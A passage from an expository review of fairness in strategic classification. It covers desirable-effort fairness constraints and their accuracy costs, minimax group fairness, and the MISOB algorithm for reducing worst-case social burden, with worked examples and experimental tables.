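An institution could instead keep a predictable rule and choose its weights so that both groups respond similarly. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies an institution that scores people without setting a passing threshold. An outside party, such as a regulator, decides which features people should improve and how to measure the difference between groups. The institution then chooses the largest difference it will tolerate, $\beta$, and looks for the best weights within that limit.

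If the weights are $w$, the changes that members of group $g$ make directly are

$$e_g = A_g^{-1} C^{\top} \Pi_g w.$$

Here $\Pi_g$ picks out the part of the rule that the group can learn from its peers, $C$ records how a change in one feature affects others, and $A_g$ contains the group's costs. One way to measure the difference is to sum the gaps between $e_1$ and $e_2$ over all features, giving more weight to the more desirable ones.

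Suppose a person's quality depends on one feature with a true weight of 1, and changing the feature by $z$ takes $z^2$ units of effort in the advantaged group and $2z^2$ in the disadvantaged group. If the institution uses the weight $w$, the advantaged group improves by $w/2$ and the disadvantaged group by $w/4$, a difference of $w/4$.

| Tolerated difference | Weight | Improvement, advantaged | Improvement, disadvantaged | Accuracy loss |
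|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference shrinks because both groups improve less. With zero tolerance and only one feature that matters, the institution has to ignore that feature, so no useful rule satisfies the constraint. With several independent features and full information, it would have to ignore every desirable feature that one group finds harder to change. Efthymiou and colleagues acknowledge that a strict tolerance can leave only trivial rules, and they advise institutions to relax it until the trade-off is reasonable or to consider another measure of the difference.

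The constraint also concerns how much people change, not how much effort the change takes. Even if both groups improved by the same amount in this example, the disadvantaged group would have to put in twice the effort. Equal improvement may be a good goal for a school, but it isn't equal effort in the sense of the social gap.

To help institutions judge the price in advance, Efthymiou and colleagues derive upper limits on the loss. When the constraint has flat sides, as the sum of absolute differences does, the loss in accuracy is at most

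$$\left[H(M)\,\lVert (M w' - \beta \mathbf{1})_+ \rVert\right]^2,$$

where $w'$ is the most accurate rule without the constraint. The expression in the norm measures how far that rule breaks the constraint, and $H(M)$ converts this into a distance between weights. In the example with a tolerance of 0.10, the rule breaks the constraint by 0.15 and the conversion factor is 4, so the limit is 0.36, exactly the actual loss.

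A more general limit on the accuracy loss, $4\max(\lVert w^\star \rVert, 1)$ for true weights $w^\star$, doesn't depend on the tolerance and is not very informative. If the true weights have a length of 1 or less, the limit is 4, but setting every weight to zero satisfies both of the paper's main constraints with a loss of at most 1. The paper also equates accuracy loss with the squared distance between weights, which is correct only if the features have a special distribution. The limits are therefore better guides to how far the rule must move from the true weights than to how many people it will misjudge.

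A regulator might object only when the advantaged group has the stronger incentive to improve. This generally makes the best rule much harder to compute, even though it sounds more lenient. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore use a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. In their main example, it limits the advantaged group's improvement as if the other group did not improve at all. This guarantees the fairness the regulator asked for but causes some further loss.

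In experiments on *Adult*, the researchers treated education, occupation and type of employer as the desirable features and compared groups by age, country and education. The constraint reduced accuracy most when the groups were defined by education, and accuracy also recovered most slowly in that case as the tolerance grew. When the researchers also gave the groups different costs, accuracy fell for age and country too, but only under strict tolerances. The loss of accuracy is therefore greatest when the groups differ in the features that the regulator wants people to improve. On Taiwanese credit data, the limits that accounted for the constraint's shape closely matched the actual losses, while the general limits were far too high. Both experiments used assumed costs.

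### Helping the group that is worst off

Several of these remedies narrow a gap partly by making the advantaged group worse off. A minimax rule instead makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, even if the groups remain unequal. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, apply this idea to error rates by looking for the rule whose highest group error rate is as low as possible after everyone has responded to it.

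For a class of separable costs, one paper shows that the institution needs to consider only rules that set one threshold per group and require every applicant to meet all of them. The paper's algorithm tries every combination of thresholds, so it becomes slow when there are many groups. With 1,000 people, there are about a million combinations for two groups and a trillion for four. For other costs, the paper uses a faster method that produces a random mix of rules, from which the institution draws one and publishes it before people respond. In experiments on real data, a simplified version of this method did better for the worst-off group than rules that ignored strategic behaviour.

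But a low error rate doesn't mean low effort. Diana and colleagues say their notion of fairness concerns outcomes, while most work on groups in strategic classification concerns costs. In the lender's example, with evenly spread scores and a true cutoff of 60 for both groups, the minimax bar is about 78.3. At that bar, the lender misjudges the same number of people in each group, but the mistakes favour the advantaged group. A qualified applicant who starts at 65 still needs 0.80 units of effort in the disadvantaged group and 0.67 in the advantaged group.

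*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* applies the minimax idea to effort itself. It splits a group's social burden into two factors, the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects and the average effort those people need to get accepted. Equal opportunity equalizes only the first factor. The paper's algorithm, MISOB, tries to reduce the burden wherever it is high:

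1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each qualified person $i$, calculate the effort $b_i$ needed to get accepted, which is zero for those already accepted.
3. Retrain the classifier, giving each person the weight $1 + \alpha N b_i / \sum_j b_j$, where $N$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ controls how much burden matters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

MISOB never uses group membership, so an institution that can't legally or practically use that information can still run the algorithm. The institution needs group membership only to check the results. The table shows results on *Adult* with $\alpha = 0.3$, averaged over ten runs. Effort is the distance to an accepted set of features that a standard search method finds.

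| Groups compared | Highest group burden, ordinary | Highest group burden, MISOB | Gap, ordinary | Gap, MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.56 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Gender | 4.73 | 2.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Race and gender combined | 5.13 | 3.37 | 1.79 | 1.32 |

Across all nine comparisons, which include two other search methods, MISOB lowered the highest burden by 27% to 45%, but the gap grew in six of them. In the first row, the lowest group burden fell from 4.53 to 2.16. The worst-off group's burden fell by less than that, but it still fell substantially. Someone who judged the two classifiers by the gap alone would choose the one that burdens every racial group more.

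A standard method for enforcing equal opportunity, applied to gender for comparison, produced an acceptance rate of 0.00 for both men and women. It equalized the treatment of qualified people by rejecting practically everyone, and the highest burden rose to 24.46.

MISOB didn't reduce overall accuracy in these experiments, although it could with $\alpha$ above 0.5. The ordinary classifier was mediocre, so it was possible to reduce the burden without losing accuracy, as it is with other mediocre models. In the racial group where the ordinary classifier did worst, it accepted 27% of qualified people, while MISOB accepted 52%.

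Part of the gain may come from a lower cutoff. Giving more weight to rejected qualified people pushes a classifier towards accepting more applicants, and the main experiments don't compare MISOB with an ordinary classifier that has a lower cutoff. The algorithm also treats people's features as fixed during training. If applicants can game the new rule, the institution may admit more unqualified people than it expected and raise the cutoff again.
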